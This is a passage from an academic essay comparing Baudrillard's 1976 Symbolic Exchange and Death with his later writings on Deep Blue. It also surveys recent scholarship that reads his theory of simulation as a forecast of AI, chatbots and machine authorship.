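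The argument that the later essays break with the 1976 book starts with who controls whom. In the 1976 book, planners, pollsters and sellers probe people, who have to keep responding. In the later essays, people hand over their thinking without anyone having to extract it. In the chess essays, Baudrillard is interested in IBM mainly for its cunning programmers, although the 1996 match had reportedly brought the company more than $250 million worth of free advertising. When he wrote *The Consumer Society*, he would probably have begun with the advertising. Genosko brings the company back into the analysis by following its next game-playing machine, Watson, from a television quiz to work in financial services.

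In *The Perfect Crime* (1995), his book on what he calls the murder of reality, Baudrillard says that the crime has neither murderer nor victim, because the two are ultimately the same. This idea fits a world in which people give up their own faculties, but it leaves no one to accuse of controlling anyone else. He had begun to move toward this view in 1976, when he wrote that domination no longer referred to a dominant class. But he still called it domination then, and looked for a way to end it.

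### From graffiti to useless thought

In the 1976 preface, Baudrillard argues that class struggle can't defeat the code, because the system absorbs any opposition that stays on its own level. He takes a rule from the communication theorist Anthony Wilden, who held that dissent must be of a higher logical type than whatever it opposes. A logical type is a level of description. A rule about the moves in a game, for example, is one level above the moves. Similarly, a voter moves up a level by contesting the two-party system, but not by switching parties.

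Baudrillard asks, "Can we fight DNA?" He answers that perhaps only death, by which he means death's reversibility, belongs to a higher order than the code. He expects a great deal from this reversibility because he thinks a system becomes more fragile as it approaches perfection, until a gentle push in the right place brings it down.

The New York graffiti writers seemed to Baudrillard to be giving such a push. He says that a thousand youths with marker pens and spray cans were enough to scramble the city's signals, and compares them to the Czechs who changed the street names in Prague to confuse the Russians. The comparison overstates the graffiti's effect, because the soldiers needed street names to find their way, while the New York trains still ran with SUPERKOOL written on them. Baudrillard himself reports that the movement had stopped, or at least lost its violence, by the time he wrote.

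He also complains that admirers had turned graffiti into art. Yet a few pages earlier he quotes with approval the graffiti writer SUPERKOOL, who boasted that the writers had become "the strongest art movement to hit the city of New York" and so apparently didn't mind graffiti being called art.

In the texts on Deep Blue, Baudrillard replaces the crowd and the sacrifice first with weak play, and then with what he calls "the radical uselessness of thought". He even considers the computer's win good fortune. He argues that once machines have taken over calculation and information, nobody has to think for a purpose, and a person can think "in return". In his account of *Impossible Exchange*, O'Mahoney reads impossible exchange as an extension of symbolic exchange, concerned with things that have no equivalent and therefore no value. Useless thought would be one of these things.

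The vocabulary of return survives, but purposeless thinking fails as an answer by the standard of *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Baudrillard explained power there as giving what can't be returned. A machine that relieves people of calculation gives them something of this kind, and Genosko describes perfected artificial intelligence as a "gift without return". Purposeless thinking can't cancel the debt, because neither the machine nor the company that owns it receives anything. The graffiti at least appeared on city property, where the authorities had to deal with it. On how to escape the code, then, the later essays break with the 1976 book more than they continue it. The renunciation of freedom that Nicol and Fantin find in Baudrillard follows from his theory of the gift much more naturally than his pleasure at Kasparov's defeat does.

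In 1998 Kasparov tried something that fits neither scheme, a match in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. He had recently beaten Topalov 4–0, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics and made human creativity matter more, though the score supports only the first conclusion.

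### Did he predict generative AI?

Nicol and Fantin (2025), in *Jean Baudrillard Predicted AI 30 Years Ago*, make the boldest claim for him. Their evidence comes from after the 1976 book: his theory of information from the late 1970s, *Simulacra and Simulation*, and his 1986 remark that "a screen and a network" had replaced the scene and the mirror. It was perceptive to foresee life on networked screens at a time when advanced communication meant fax machines, answering machines and Minitel, a French online service that preceded the internet.

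Artificial intelligence had been a research field under that name since 1956, so Baudrillard could not predict its existence, but he could predict how people would use it. His best candidate for a correct prediction is that people would hand over their thinking to machines. He was wrong about the machines themselves in at least one important respect, since he expected their programmes to confine them much more tightly than they have.

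Freund (2025), in *All watched over by machines of loving grace*, proposes the term "meta-simulacra" for AI systems that go beyond simulation and construct reality, through loops in which predictions shape behaviour, which then shapes the next predictions. The 1976 book already describes this loop in its pages on polls and the media, so Freund's paper is better evidence for continuity than its new term suggests.

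Caruso (2025) draws on Baudrillard's later idea of "integral reality", a world made wholly transparent. In her reading, Baudrillard fears that AI, by transcribing the world into mathematics, will remove its uncertainty, finitude and chaos. In 1976 he had said almost the opposite, that the system runs on indeterminacy and leaves individual outcomes to chance. The earlier account fits language models better, because they usually pick each next word partly at random, using probabilities the model has calculated.

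Chatbots fit the theory of the test less well, because the user can type anything and the machine has to reply. Gjerde (2025), in *‘AI-human romance,’ or, The deconstruction of love*, uses hyperreality, Baudrillard's term for a reality that always already comes from a model, to study the millions of people who, he says, are entering "love relationships" with chatbots. Baudrillard's suspicion of feedback applies here too, since a companion designed to please can return people's own wishes to them. The test does appear in its pure form when chatbots are trained, as companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the model accordingly.

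In *AI's Perfect Crime*, François Debrix draws on *The Perfect Crime* instead. He doubts that giving machines human values will keep them subordinate to human needs, because the machines might perfect those values into something nobody intended. This resembles Baudrillard's 1976 idea that a system reverses as it nears perfection. But Baudrillard hoped at the time that the reversal would free people from the system, while Debrix expects people to lose control of it.

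The journal Baudrillard Now (2026) has essays on deepfakes and on generative AI as a "desert of the real", a phrase from *Simulacra and Simulation*. Cooley (2025), in *Authored Intelligence*, suspects that the loss of reality bothers people less than the thought of a machine as an author. Her example is *Hypnocracy*, a book about media and power that the Italian publisher Andrea Colamedici wrote with the help of AI under the name of Jianwei Xun, an author he had invented. The book's thesis, that the world known through media has no verifiable points of reference, was familiar from Baudrillard, and Cooley argues that people were disturbed by the machine's authorship instead. If she is right, they were asking how a machine compares with a human being. Baudrillard associated that question with the automaton and believed that it had disappeared with the French Revolution.
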